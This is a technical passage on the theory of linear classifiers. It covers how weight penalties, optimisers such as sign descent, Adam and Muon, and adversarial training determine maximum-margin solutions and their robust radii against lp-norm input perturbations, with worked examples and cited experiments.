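Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, prove that such a limit need not even be a local optimum of the margin problem in the network's weights. In the example, giving both weights of the second feature a small value ε adds 2ε² to the squared norm but lets the first feature's weights shrink, which removes about 6ε². For depth-2 diagonal networks, they also prove that a limit is a global optimum if every neuron has at least one non-zero weight, and they note that gradient descent often reaches such limits in practice. At greater depths, they give examples where the limit is not a local optimum even though every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training point.

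The same gap affects the use of these penalties to find sparse networks. Nakhleh and Nowak recommend their lp objective partly because it is differentiable away from zero and so compatible with gradient descent. But their sparsity guarantees apply only to its global minimisers, and they describe the objective as highly non-convex.

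## What a quasi-norm margin says about attacks

A vanishing lp penalty with p below 1 still leads to the largest lp margin, but that margin is not the robust radius for any attack. It gives only a weaker guarantee against l-infinity attacks, and an l1 penalty always does at least as well against them on the training set.

### No attack matches the quasi-norm

Let S be any set of perturbations that an attacker may add to an input. It doesn't have to be a ball, or even convex. For a point labelled +1, the most that the attacker can lower the score is

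D(w) = max { −w·δ : δ in S }

For each fixed δ, −w·δ is linear in w, so D is a maximum of linear functions and is convex for any S. The prediction stays the same under attack exactly when the score is larger than D(w). So for the lp margin to be the robust radius, an attacker with budget ε would need D(w) = ε‖w‖ₚ for every w. With p = 1/2, the damage would have to be 4ε at the weights (1, 1) and ε at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But convexity and scaling limit the damage at (1, 1) to the sum of the other two, 2ε.

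A more direct argument also covers attackers whose allowed perturbations depend on the input. If two linear classifiers both label x + δ correctly for every allowed δ, then so does the classifier with the sum of their weights, because its score is the sum of their scores. For the single point (1, 1) with label +1, again with p = 1/2, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have lp margin 1, but their sum has margin 2/4 = 0.5. If the margin were the robust radius, both classifiers would withstand an attack of size 0.9 but their sum would not, which is impossible.

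A quasi-norm fails to be the damage function of an attack set only because it is not convex. Any finite convex function of the weights that doubles when the weights double is the damage function of some attack set.

The dual-norm formula gives the l-infinity norm for both the lp quasi-norm and the l1 norm, so taking the dual of lp twice gives l1 rather than lp.

For linear convolutional networks, Faghri and colleagues guarantee the largest robust radius against attacks with bounded Fourier coefficients only at depth 2. At greater depths the implied penalty is a quasi-norm, so even a global optimum may not have the largest radius.

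### The guarantee that remains

For p below 1 and weights with k non-zero entries,

‖w‖₁ ≤ ‖w‖ₚ ≤ k^(1/p − 1) ‖w‖₁

The left inequality follows from scaling w so that ‖w‖ₚ = 1. Every |wⱼ| is then at most 1, so |wⱼ| ≤ |wⱼ|ᵖ, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1. The right inequality holds because the average of |wⱼ|ᵖ over the non-zero weights is at most the p-th power of their average absolute value, with equality when those weights have equal absolute values.

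The l-infinity radius is the smallest value of label times score, divided by ‖w‖₁. The lp margin is the same value divided by the larger ‖w‖ₚ, so it is a lower bound on the radius. If you already have the classifier, you don't need this bound, because you can calculate the radius directly. The inequalities are more useful for comparing penalties.

Let u solve the minimum-norm problem for lp and v solve it for l1, and let k now be the number of non-zero weights in v. Then

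‖u‖₁ ≤ ‖u‖ₚ ≤ ‖v‖ₚ ≤ k^(1/p − 1) ‖v‖₁ ≤ d^(1/p − 1) ‖v‖₁

The second step holds because u has the smallest lp size of all weights that satisfy the constraints, and the last holds because k can't exceed d. Each radius is 1 divided by the l1 norm, so the l-infinity radius of the lp maximum-margin classifier is at least d^(1 − 1/p) times the best possible one.

The version with k is often much better, because some l1 solution has at most as many non-zero weights as there are training points. For 100 images with 3,072 values each, the guaranteed fractions are:

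| p | Using d = 3,072 | Using k ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

If some l1 solution uses only one feature, then k = 1 and the lp classifier has the full radius for every p below 1. This happens with the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) from the earlier sections.

It doesn't happen with the points (3, 1) and (1, 3), already multiplied by their labels. The largest l-infinity radius for these points is 2, which the equal weights (1/4, 1/4) achieve. The sparse weights (1, 0) have a radius of only 1, because lowering the first feature of (1, 3) by 1 brings the score to zero.

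| p | lp maximum-margin weights | lp margin | l-infinity radius | Radius guaranteed by d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2/3 | equal | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1/2 | equal or sparse | 1.00 | 2 or 1 | 1.00 |
| 2/5 | sparse | 1.00 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1/3 | sparse | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |

The bound is exact at p = 1/2. The exponential loss breaks the tie in favour of the sparse weights, so a vanishing penalty with that loss gives exactly half the best radius. The lp margin changes continuously with p, but the radius drops from 2 to 1 as p passes 1/2.

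No better bound that depends only on d and p is possible, as an example with d points shows. Each point has the value d^(1/p) − d + 1 in a different coordinate and 1 everywhere else. A weight vector with a single non-zero entry and one with d equal entries tie for the largest lp margin, but their l-infinity radii are 1 and d^(1/p − 1), respectively. With ten features and p = 1/2, the large value is 91 and the radii are 1 and 10.

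The guarantee is weaker against l2 and l1 attacks. The same chain of inequalities guarantees a fraction d^(1/2 − 1/p) of the best l2 radius and d^(−1/p) of the best l1 radius. In the two-point example, the sparse weights have a radius of 1 against all three attacks, while the equal weights have a radius of 2 against l-infinity, 2.83 against l2 and 4 against l1. At p = 1/2, the example attains all three bounds.

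### Attackers with a quasi-norm budget

Now suppose the quasi-norm limits the attack, so the attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε for some p below 1. Every such δ also has ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε, so it can't lower a linear score by more than ε times the largest absolute weight. Changing only the feature with that weight by ε achieves this drop, and this is allowed because a change to one feature has the same size in lp as in l1. The worst case is therefore the same as for an l1 attacker, and the ordinary l-infinity penalty gives the largest robust radius.

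This is an instance of a general rule in robust optimisation. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) notes that replacing the set of possible perturbations with its closed convex hull does not change a robust linear problem. For an lp ball with p below 1, that hull is the l1 ball.

The two attackers have different options. Changing 100 features by 0.01 each has size 100 at p = 1/2 but size 1 in l1, so with a budget of 1 only the l1 attacker can make this change. The extra options never let the l1 attacker do more damage to a linear score, but they may let it do more damage to a neural network.

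This result does not apply to attacks that change a few pixels. The sum of |δⱼ|ᵖ tends to the number of changed pixels as p goes to 0, but that number does not limit how far each pixel moves. If pixels could take any value, changing one pixel with a non-zero weight would be enough to flip any linear classifier. In practice, the range of valid pixel values limits how far each pixel can move.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) analyse this case in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*. A pixel's contribution to the drop in a linear score is its absolute weight times the distance it can move in the direction that lowers the score. If an attacker can change t pixels within their valid range, the largest possible drop is the sum of the t largest contributions. When every pixel starts in the middle of a range from −1 to 1, the convex hull of the attack set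 is the part of the l1 ball of radius t that lies inside the range.

For example, if six such pixels have weights 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the attacker can change two of them, the largest drop is 4 + 2 = 6. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 and no limit on the range could cause a drop of 8 by moving the first pixel twice as far as is valid. An attacker who could change all six pixels within the range could cause a drop of 10. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also show that the l1 ball has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels, which makes the difference in damage easy to overlook.

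For centred inputs, the matching penalty is therefore the sum of the t largest absolute weights. This is a true norm, equal to the l-infinity norm when t = 1 and the l1 norm when t is the number of pixels. The l-infinity penalty exactly matches only single-pixel attacks. For inputs that aren't centred, the distances differ between images, so no single norm on the weights describes the attack.

The same penalty appears in linear regression. In *The Trimmed Lasso*, Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder (2017) consider an adversary who may corrupt at most k features, each by a bounded amount across the dataset. Minimising the worst-case error leads to a penalty on the sum of the k largest absolute weights. They also study a non-convex penalty, the trimmed lasso, which is the sum of all the absolute weights except the k largest. It comes from an optimistic version of the problem, in which the modeller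 chooses the corruption that most improves the fit. A non-convex penalty can therefore be interpreted in terms of data errors, though not worst-case ones.

"Sparse attack" can also have a looser meaning. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) uses it for perturbations concentrated on a few pixels, disregarding tiny changes elsewhere that a count of changed pixels would include. Its experiments cover p from 1 to 2, so they don't test quasi-norm attacks.

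An older experiment compared how well classifiers trained with different penalties withstand attackers who change only a few features. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained linear support vector machines to detect spam from 200 words and malicious PDF files from 114 keyword counts. For each dataset they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. The attacker knew the classifier and could add or remove words in the spam, but could only add keywords to the PDFs. The classifier with the l-infinity penalty was the most secure, because its detection fell most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

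It also gave dense weights, which are a disadvantage on small devices. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed mixing the l1 and l-infinity norms, which gave much sparser weights but somewhat less security. They tuned all the classifiers on a score that rewarded even and sparse weights as well as accuracy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Sparse weights and measured robustness

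People use penalties with p below 1 mainly to obtain sparse models, which need less storage and computation. The strongest theoretical support is Nakhleh and Nowak's theorem that a small enough p gives the sparsest networks with one hidden layer. For each neuron, they multiply the input weights by the output weight and penalise the p-th powers of the results. With N training points, every solution has at most N active neurons. Their proof suggests only one method for finding how small p must be, and it involves checking exponentially many candidates.

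In small experiments on synthetic data, Nakhleh and Nowak trained networks with an lp penalty, using p = 0.4, 0.7 and 1. All three penalties made networks much sparser than weight decay or no penalty did, and earlier in training. The networks with p = 0.4 were the sparsest, and on the dataset with a single input variable, they reached the sparsest possible solution. Nakhleh and Nowak mention robustness as a possible benefit of sparsity but don't test it.

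For networks with a single input, they prove a result that does imply robustness. For every p up to 1, the solution is nowhere steeper than the steepest straight line between neighbouring training points. Suppose the targets are +1 and −1, and the closest two inputs with opposite labels are a distance g apart. The steepest line then has slope 2/g, so moving a training input by less than g/2 changes the output by less than 1 and can't flip its sign. No classifier can have a larger robust radius on this data, because a change of g/2 can move either of the closest two inputs to their midpoint. However, an l1 penalty gives the same guarantee, and they prove no such bound for networks with more inputs.

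Experiments on sparsity and robustness have mostly used pruning, which sets small weights to zero and retrains the rest. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pruned linear classifiers of handwritten digits in 16 rounds, removing a third of the remaining weights each time. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks of size 0.1 tended to rise as the weights became sparser, until accuracy on unaltered images began to fall. Robustness to l2 attacks stayed level or fell slightly. For classifiers that tell 1s from 7s, the average l2 change needed to flip a prediction fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round.

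This fits the theory for linear classifiers. Guo and colleagues show that the average l2 distance is largest when the weights point along the difference between the class means, which is usually a dense vector. Sparsity helps against l-infinity attacks only if it lowers the l1 norm relative to the scores. For example, with the points (3, 1) and (1, 3), the sparser classifier is less robust.

In neural networks, Guo and colleagues found that moderate pruning improved robustness to both kinds of attack, while extreme pruning could reverse the gain. They also tested two small digit classifiers that had already been compressed heavily:

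| Network | Weights equal to zero | Accuracy under l-infinity attack | Average l2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, sparse | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, sparse | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The l-infinity figures may overstate robustness because they come from the fast gradient sign method, which only approximates the worst perturbation for a neural network.

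More recent work uses stronger attacks and combines pruning with adversarial training. In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained WideResNet-28-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 90% or 95% of the classifier's weights removed. They measured its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. HYDRA and MAD are earlier pruning methods.

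| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.2% | 47.5% |
| MAD | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| New method without its weight penalty | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| New method with its weight penalty | 54.1% | 53.5% |

The weight penalty takes the logarithm of the sum of squared weights in each layer and adds these up over the layers. At 95% sparsity it raises robust accuracy by almost 8 percentage points, so the number of non-zero weights alone is a poor predictor of robustness. Feng and colleagues attribute the losses at high sparsity to ill-conditioned weight matrices, which stretch inputs far more in some directions than in others.

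They also report that moderate sparsity raises accuracy under another attack, PGD, from 68.7% for the dense network to 72.8% at 90% sparsity. The 72.8% is hard to reconcile with the 57.6% they list elsewhere for the same architecture, sparsity and attack, so it is weak evidence for a benefit.

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues trained with an lp penalty below 1, so their results don't show how such a penalty would affect robustness.

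## Penalties, optimisers and adversarial training compared on linear models

A vanishing penalty leads to a maximum-margin classifier, but several optimisers also converge to one without any penalty, and the choice of optimiser determines the norm used to measure the margin. Adversarial training can also produce one, but only if the user sets the attack size ε close to the largest achievable robust radius.

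### Training with a small penalty

The l1 and l-infinity norms have kinks where the slope is undefined, so Faghri and colleagues trained their penalised classifiers with proximal gradient methods instead of ordinary gradient descent. Each iteration has two parts. A gradient step on the loss takes the weights from w to v = w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. A proximal step then replaces v with the vector u that minimises

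½‖u − v‖₂² + ηλ‖u‖

This second step has a simple form for all three norms. With t = ηλ:

| Penalty | Proximal step | Result for v = (3, 1) and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | move every weight towards zero by t, stopping at zero | (2, 0) |
| l2 | shorten the whole vector by t, stopping at zero | (2.05, 0.68) |
| l-infinity | cap the largest absolute weights at a common level, chosen so that the reductions add up to t | (2, 1) |

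In each case the proximal step moves the weights by at most ηλ, measured in the dual norm, which makes a tiny λ hard to use. Suppose we run the method twice from the same starting point on the logistic loss, once with an l1 penalty and once without, using a step size small enough for gradient descent to be stable. Gradient steps can't increase the distance between the two runs, and each proximal step adds at most ηλ√d to it in the l2 norm. With 100 features, η = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁷, the runs are at most 0.01 apart after 10,000 steps. The penalised run is then almost the same as plain gradient descent, which moves towards the l2 maximum margin rather than the l1 one.

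λ has to be small enough for the limit theorem to be useful, but large enough for the penalty to have an effect in the available time. This compromise is worse because the margin converges slowly, at a logarithmic rate in λ. Rounding errors add to the difficulty, because the gradient of the loss is as small as λ near the solution. The hinge loss avoids most of these problems, since it gives the exact maximum-margin classifier at a positive λ.

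### Steepest descent without a penalty

If the penalised problem has a unique solution, any solver that works will find it. Without a penalty, the optimiser decides which separating classifier training approaches. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, worked out this choice for steepest descent, a family of methods with one member for each norm. At every iteration, steepest descent finds the Δ that minimises

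∇L(w)·Δ + ½‖Δ‖²

and moves the weights by ηΔ. The norm sets the cost of a move.

| Norm in the update | Method | What one step changes | Attack norm with the largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | coordinate descent | only the weight with the steepest slope | l-infinity |
| l2 | gradient descent | each weight in proportion to its slope | l2 |
| l-infinity | sign descent | every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its slope | l1 |

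The theorem states that, for separable data and the exponential loss, the margin in the update's norm converges to the largest possible margin in that norm, from any starting point and with any step sizes below a known bound. If only one direction has that margin, the direction of the weights converges to it. Faghri and colleagues combined this result with duality to get the last column of the table.

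In the two-point example, with (2, 1) labelled +1 and (−2, −1) labelled −1, the gradient always lies along (2, 1). Starting from zero, coordinate descent therefore changes only the first weight and keeps the direction (1, 0), gradient descent follows (2, 1), and sign descent follows (1, 1).

For very small steps there is a short proof of the general result. Start at zero with the average exponential loss, which equals 1 there. Let γ be the largest margin, and let S be the distance travelled so far, measured in the update's norm. Moving in the maximum-margin direction would lower the loss by at least γ times its current value per unit of distance. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast as any other direction, so after distance S the loss is at most exp(−γS). The nearest training point alone contributes exp(−m)/n, where m is its label times score, so

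m ≥ γS − log n

The norm R of the weights can't exceed S. Dividing by R shows that the margin is at least γ − (log n)/R, the same bound as for the penalty path at equal weight norm.

The result depends on the loss. With the squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues found that steepest descent in a general norm can fail to find the smallest-norm solution even as the step size goes to zero. The optimiser matters too. On separable data, the limiting direction of AdaGrad, which scales each weight's step by its past gradients, depends on the starting point and step size even with losses like the exponential.

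For p strictly between 1 and infinity, Sun and colleagues offer an alternative based on mirror descent, which applies the gradient step to transformed weights. They transform each weight wⱼ to |wⱼ|^(p−1) with its sign kept, subtract η times the loss's derivative with respect to wⱼ, and transform back. With the logistic loss, the weights converge in direction to the lp maximum-margin solution. Each weight updates independently, whereas steepest descent in a general lp norm needs the norm of the whole gradient at each step. The method can't use p = 1, because the transformation would discard the size of each weight.

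### Mini-batches, Adam and Muon

The theorem assumes that every step uses the whole training set, but in practice people usually compute each gradient on a small random batch. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) shows that this can make sign descent fail completely.

The weights (1, 1) correctly classify both the point (1, −0.5) with label +1 and the point (0.5, −1) with label −1. With one point per batch, the first point moves the weights along (1, −1) and the second moves them along (−1, 1). If the weights start at zero, they stay on the line through zero along these directions, where they classify at most one point correctly, whatever the step size or shuffling order. With both points in the batch, the first step moves the weights along (1, 1), which classifies both points correctly.

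The problem arises because the sign of an average gradient differs from the average of the signs. Ordinary mini-batch gradient descent keeps the gradient's size. According to earlier work cited by Li, Tang and Zou, it still reaches the l2 maximum margin if the step size is small enough.

Li, Tang and Zou study two remedies for the methods that discard the gradient's size:

- **Momentum** replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones. If β is the share of the old average kept at each step, m the number of batches per pass through the data and R the largest l1 norm of an input, the margin eventually comes arbitrarily close to γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R, or exceeds it, as long as this quantity is positive.
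- **Variance reduction** corrects each batch gradient using a full gradient computed once per pass. It recovers the exact maximum margin at any batch size, though with a slower guaranteed rate.

The momentum bound is very loose. With ten batches and β = 0.99, it subtracts 19.8R from a margin that can't exceed 2R, so it guarantees nothing. Yet in an experiment with 200 points and ten batches, Li, Tang and Zou found that normalised gradient descent (the l2 member of the family) converged to the maximum margin at β = 0.99. It fell somewhat short at β = 0.5 and failed without momentum.

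With one example per batch and neither remedy, training can succeed and still approach a different classifier. Li, Tang and Zou prove this for data in which each class lies along its own axis and the inputs have different lengths. The limit then depends on the number of examples in each class, not on the lengths of the inputs, although the shortest inputs are the easiest to attack.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so its steps resemble those of sign descent. *From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) uses the result that full-batch Adam approaches the same l-infinity maximum margin as sign descent. On a two-class linear model, full-batch Adam therefore favours robustness to l1 attacks. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) calls this l-infinity margin the l1 margin,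 after the attack norm.

The analysis leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to prevent division by zero. In a long enough run on separable data, the gradients become much smaller than this constant. The denominator is then nearly constant, so dividing by it no longer evens out the gradients' sizes, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. The l-infinity result therefore describes Adam before that point. Mini-batches complicate the analysis further, and Kim and colleagues analyse mini-batch Adam only through a simplified stand-in.

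Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights as a matrix and sets all non-zero singular values of the averaged gradient to 1. With exact arithmetic and full batches, it approaches the largest margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. For a classifier with one row of weights per class, an l2 perturbation of size ε can change the difference between two class scores by at most √2 ε times this norm. The l2 robust radius is therefore at least the spectral margin divided by √2. With two classes, the two rows of the gradient are negatives of each other, so the gradient has a single non-zero singular value. Muon then reduces to normalised gradient descent and finds the l2 maximum margin.

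### Adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss

As shown earlier, adversarial training of a linear classifier replaces m, the label times the score, with m − ε‖w‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual of the attack norm. Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023) derive this for a general class of convex losses in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*.

With the exponential loss, having the norm inside the loss is almost the same as adding an ordinary penalty, because exp(−m + ε‖w‖\*) is exp(−m) times a factor that is the same for every point. Taking logarithms, adversarial training minimises

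log L(w) + ε‖w‖\*

where L is the average loss on the unaltered data. This is a penalised problem with the logarithm of the loss in place of the loss.

Let γ now be the largest robust radius. For weights of large norm R in the best direction, log L is roughly −γR, so the objective is roughly (ε − γ)R. There is a finite minimiser if ε is above γ, but not if ε is below γ, because the objective then keeps falling as R grows. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves both statements and shows that, for ε above γ, the solution also minimises L(w) + λ‖w‖\* for some λ. Comparing the slopes of the two objectives gives λ = εL(w).

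Conversely, by the same formula, any non-zero solution of the penalised problem solves adversarial training with ε = λ/L(w), which is never below γ. In the earlier data, with (1, 0) labelled +1 and (0, −2) labelled −1, the largest l2 radius is 0.894. The solutions for λ = 10⁻¹, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ with the squared l2 penalty also solve l2 adversarial training with ε = 0.919, 0.898 and 0.895, respectively. On separable data with the exponential loss, a weight penalty is therefore equivalent to training against attacks slightly larger than any linear classifier can withstand.

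### What happens below the largest radius

When ε is smaller than γ, every classifier with a robust radius above ε can bring the adversarial loss to zero by growing its weights. The objective doesn't favour the most robust of them, so the optimiser decides again. Li, Fang and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier that maximises

(smallest label times score − ε‖w‖\*) / ‖w‖₂

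This is the l2 maximum-margin classifier for an enlarged dataset, in which every point within ε of a training point carries the same label. For l2 attacks, the subtracted term is a constant ε, so the result is the ordinary l2 maximum margin at every ε below γ. Other attack norms give a compromise between two norms. On the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), where the largest l-infinity radius is 2, l-infinity adversarial training leads to:

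| ε used in training | Limiting direction | l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | (11, 1) | 1.92 |
| 1 or more, but below 2 | (1, 0) | **2.00** |

Here, an ε of half the largest radius, γ, is enough. In general, the final radius is only guaranteed to exceed ε, so ε must be close to γ to guarantee a radius close to the largest.

An ε close to γ also speeds up convergence. The enlarged data have a smaller margin, so the weights must grow longer before the loss becomes small, and their direction becomes more accurate as they grow. For l2 attacks, Li, Fang and colleagues show that after T steps the error in direction can be of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for training on unaltered data. This rate requires choosing ε to suit T, which requires knowing γ.

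Their result for general attacks needs step sizes that can be exponentially small in √d. Feng and Paudice later removed this restriction. They prove that, for l-infinity attacks with ε below γ, gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches the same limit with any constant step size, and the error in direction is at most of order log log t/log t after t steps. A two-point example shows that this rate can't be improved in general. One of the points is (1/2, 1/4), a scaled-down (2, 1), and the attack size corresponds to ε = 1 in the table above, where the attack exactly cancels the second feature's contribution at that point.

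Large step sizes help less here than in standard training, where they can make the loss fall faster. For any ε and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed positive level after that many steps. On such data the loss also rises at infinitely many steps, even though it tends to zero.

Setting ε exactly equal to γ can cause problems. On the points (1, 0) and (0, −2), the largest l-infinity radius is 2/3. With ε = 2/3 and the exponential loss, the weights (0, 0.35), (1, 0.85) and (10, 5.35) all minimise the adversarial loss, to rounding, at 0.945, but their robust radii are 0, 0.54 and 0.65. Faghri and colleagues warn of this kind of failure in general terms. Adversarial training averages the loss over the data, so a classifier can offset a wrong answer on one point with more confident answers on the others. A value of ε slightly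 below γ avoids the problem, because the loss can then reach zero only if the classifier withstands the attack at every point.

### Support vector machines and a shared budget

With the hinge loss, an ordinary penalty outside the loss also corresponds exactly to an attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved this for non-separable data in their 2008 work on support vector machines. Their attacker has one budget c for the whole training set and may divide it freely, so the sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most c. The worst total hinge loss is then

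Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖\*

One unit of budget can raise the total loss by at most ‖w‖\*, whichever point the attacker perturbs. To achieve this rate, the attacker needs a point whose hinge loss is already positive. Such a point always exists on non-separable data, because every classifier gets some point wrong or leaves it on the boundary. The attacker can therefore use the whole budget on that point.

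On separable data the formula can overstate the damage. If every label times score is 3, an attacker has to lower one of them by more than 2 to change the hinge loss. The equivalence therefore doesn't cover the separable data in the limit theorem. Li, Fang and colleagues also point out that the regularised problems in this line of work always have a finite minimiser.

Sharing the budget doesn't affect the robust radius, as explained earlier, but it affects the loss. With separate budgets, correctly classified points far from the boundary contribute nothing to the hinge loss even after the attack, so adversarial training is less severe than a penalty with c = nε. The two objectives are equal when each point's label times its score is at most 1.

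### Regression and the threshold for exact fitting

For regression with squared error, adversarial training minimises the average of

(|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε‖w‖\*)²

Suppose there are more features than data points and the inputs are linearly independent, so that many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the exact fit with the smallest dual norm solves the adversarial training problem if and only if the perturbation radius ε is at most a threshold that depends on the data. Ridge regression, which adds a squared l2 penalty to the squared error, and the lasso, which adds an l1 penalty, approach an exact fit only as the penalty weight λ goes to zero.

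A single data point shows why. Let x have length 1 and y = 1, with l2 attacks. As the weights move from zero towards x, the absolute error falls by 1 per unit of length and the penalty term rises by ε. Their sum is therefore smallest at a perfect fit for any ε below 1, and at zero weights for any ε above 1. The absolute error has a kink at zero and the hinge loss has one at 1, so training can reach zero error or a margin of 1, respectively, at a positive penalty strength.

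In general the threshold is 1/(n maxᵢ|αᵢ|), where αᵢ measures how strongly the smallest norm depends on the i-th target. In simulations with 60 points and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the predicted value. For larger ε, the solutions can closely resemble those from ordinary penalties. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the coefficients from l-infinity adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's. Above a second threshold, all weights are zero.

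*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) extends both thresholds to attackers who can divide their budget unevenly across the inputs. If the only limit is that the root mean square of the perturbation sizes, each measured in l-infinity, stays below ε, the problem becomes the square-root lasso, which adds an l1 penalty to the root mean squared error. The threshold for exact fitting is usually higher with this shared budget. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, −2) with targets 1 and −1, the αᵢ are 1 and −1/2, and the threshold is 0.5 with separate budgets but 0.63 with the shared one.

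These results don't transfer directly to classification. Fitting the targets +1 and −1 exactly makes the label times the score equal to 1 at every point. A maximum-margin classifier only needs this product to be at least 1, which can allow a smaller norm. The exact fit with the smallest norm therefore has the largest robust radius only if no classifier with a smaller norm keeps the product at 1 or more at every point.

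### The methods side by side

Faghri and colleagues compared penalties, optimisers and adversarial training on synthetic data. They drew training points from a standard normal distribution with 100 features and labelled them with a random linear classifier. They varied the ratio of features to points, d/n, from 1 to 32, which reduced the number of points from 100 to about three. They ran each method for 10,000 steps and repeated each setting with three random seeds. For reference, they solved the minimum-norm problem with a convex solver.

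Each penalty did best against its matching attack, and the differences grew with d/n. The same was true of the optimisers. Coordinate descent reached the largest l-infinity radius, gradient descent the largest l2 radius and sign descent the largest l1 radius.

The extreme case of a single training point gives a sense of the scale. With 100 standard normal features, the absolute values average about 0.8 and the largest is typically about 2.7. Ignoring the intercept, this gives approximate radii of:

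| Method | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 penalty or coordinate descent | **2.7** | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| l2 penalty or gradient descent | 1.25 | **10** | 37 |
| l-infinity penalty or sign descent | 0.8 | 8 | **80** |

With more training points, a classifier has less freedom to specialise in one norm, and the differences shrink.

Two small gaps remained between the trained classifiers and the convex solver's solutions, both for the l1 norm. The first arose because coordinate descent converged more slowly than gradient descent and had not fully reached its limit after 10,000 steps. The second was the shortfall of the l1-penalised classifiers mentioned earlier. Faghri and colleagues attributed it to numerical errors, but based on the drift calculation for proximal steps, the limited number of steps may also have contributed.

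Adversarial training matched the best radius only when Faghri and colleagues set its ε to the largest robust radius. This fits the theory, in which a smaller ε lets gradient descent converge to a compromise with the l2 norm and a larger ε acts like a stronger penalty.

The penalty's advantage in this experiment was avoiding a search for ε, rather than faster individual runs. Faghri and colleagues list runtimes of up to 20 minutes for the proximal and line-search methods and under two minutes for the others, including adversarial training. A linear model has an explicit worst perturbation, so adversarial training avoids most of the computation that makes it slow for neural networks.

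## Robustness on data the classifier has not seen

A vanishing penalty gives the largest robust radius on the training set, but often not the lowest robust error, which is the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong under attack. With many features and few training points, a classifier can achieve a large radius by fitting noise. A penalty of ordinary strength can then give a lower robust error, and the best norm to penalise depends on the size of the attack and on the true classifier.

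### A large radius can come from noise

Suppose each input has 8,000 independent standard normal features, the label is the sign of the first feature, and there are 1,000 training points. The true classifier puts all its weight on the first feature. In every lp attack norm, its robust radius on the training set is the smallest absolute value of that feature, typically about 0.001.

The other 7,999 features are unrelated to the label, but they outnumber the 1,000 training points, so some combination of them fits every training label exactly. The smallest weights that do this have an l2 norm of about √(1,000/7,000) ≈ 0.38, which gives an l2 radius of about 2.6. On the training set, this classifier has roughly 2,000 times the radius of the true one, but it classifies new inputs no better than chance.

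The l2 maximum-margin classifier uses the first feature only a little. Its radius is about 2.8, and it gets about 41% of new inputs wrong even without an attack. A stronger l2 penalty doesn't help. As λ becomes very large, penalised logistic regression approaches the direction found by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results, and that direction also has an error of about 41%.

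### A positive penalty can beat the limit without label noise

The strength of the penalty matters much more if training includes l-infinity attacks. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied this case on the same kind of data in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They trained logistic regression adversarially, with an attack size of 0.1 and a ridge (squared l2) penalty, on 1,000 points with eight features each and no label noise.

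Robust error here is measured against consistent perturbations, which leave the true classifier's score unchanged. In this example, the attacker may therefore change every feature except the first. Without this restriction, an attack of size 0.1 could move about 8% of inputs across the true boundary, so even the true classifier would have a robust error of about 8%.

Once λ was small enough, the classifier labelled every training point correctly under attack. Lowering λ further widened the robust margin but substantially raised both standard and robust error on new data. Stopping gradient descent early avoided this increase in error. Donhauser and colleagues also derived exact error formulas for the limit in which the numbers of features and training points grow in proportion, and simulations closely matched them.

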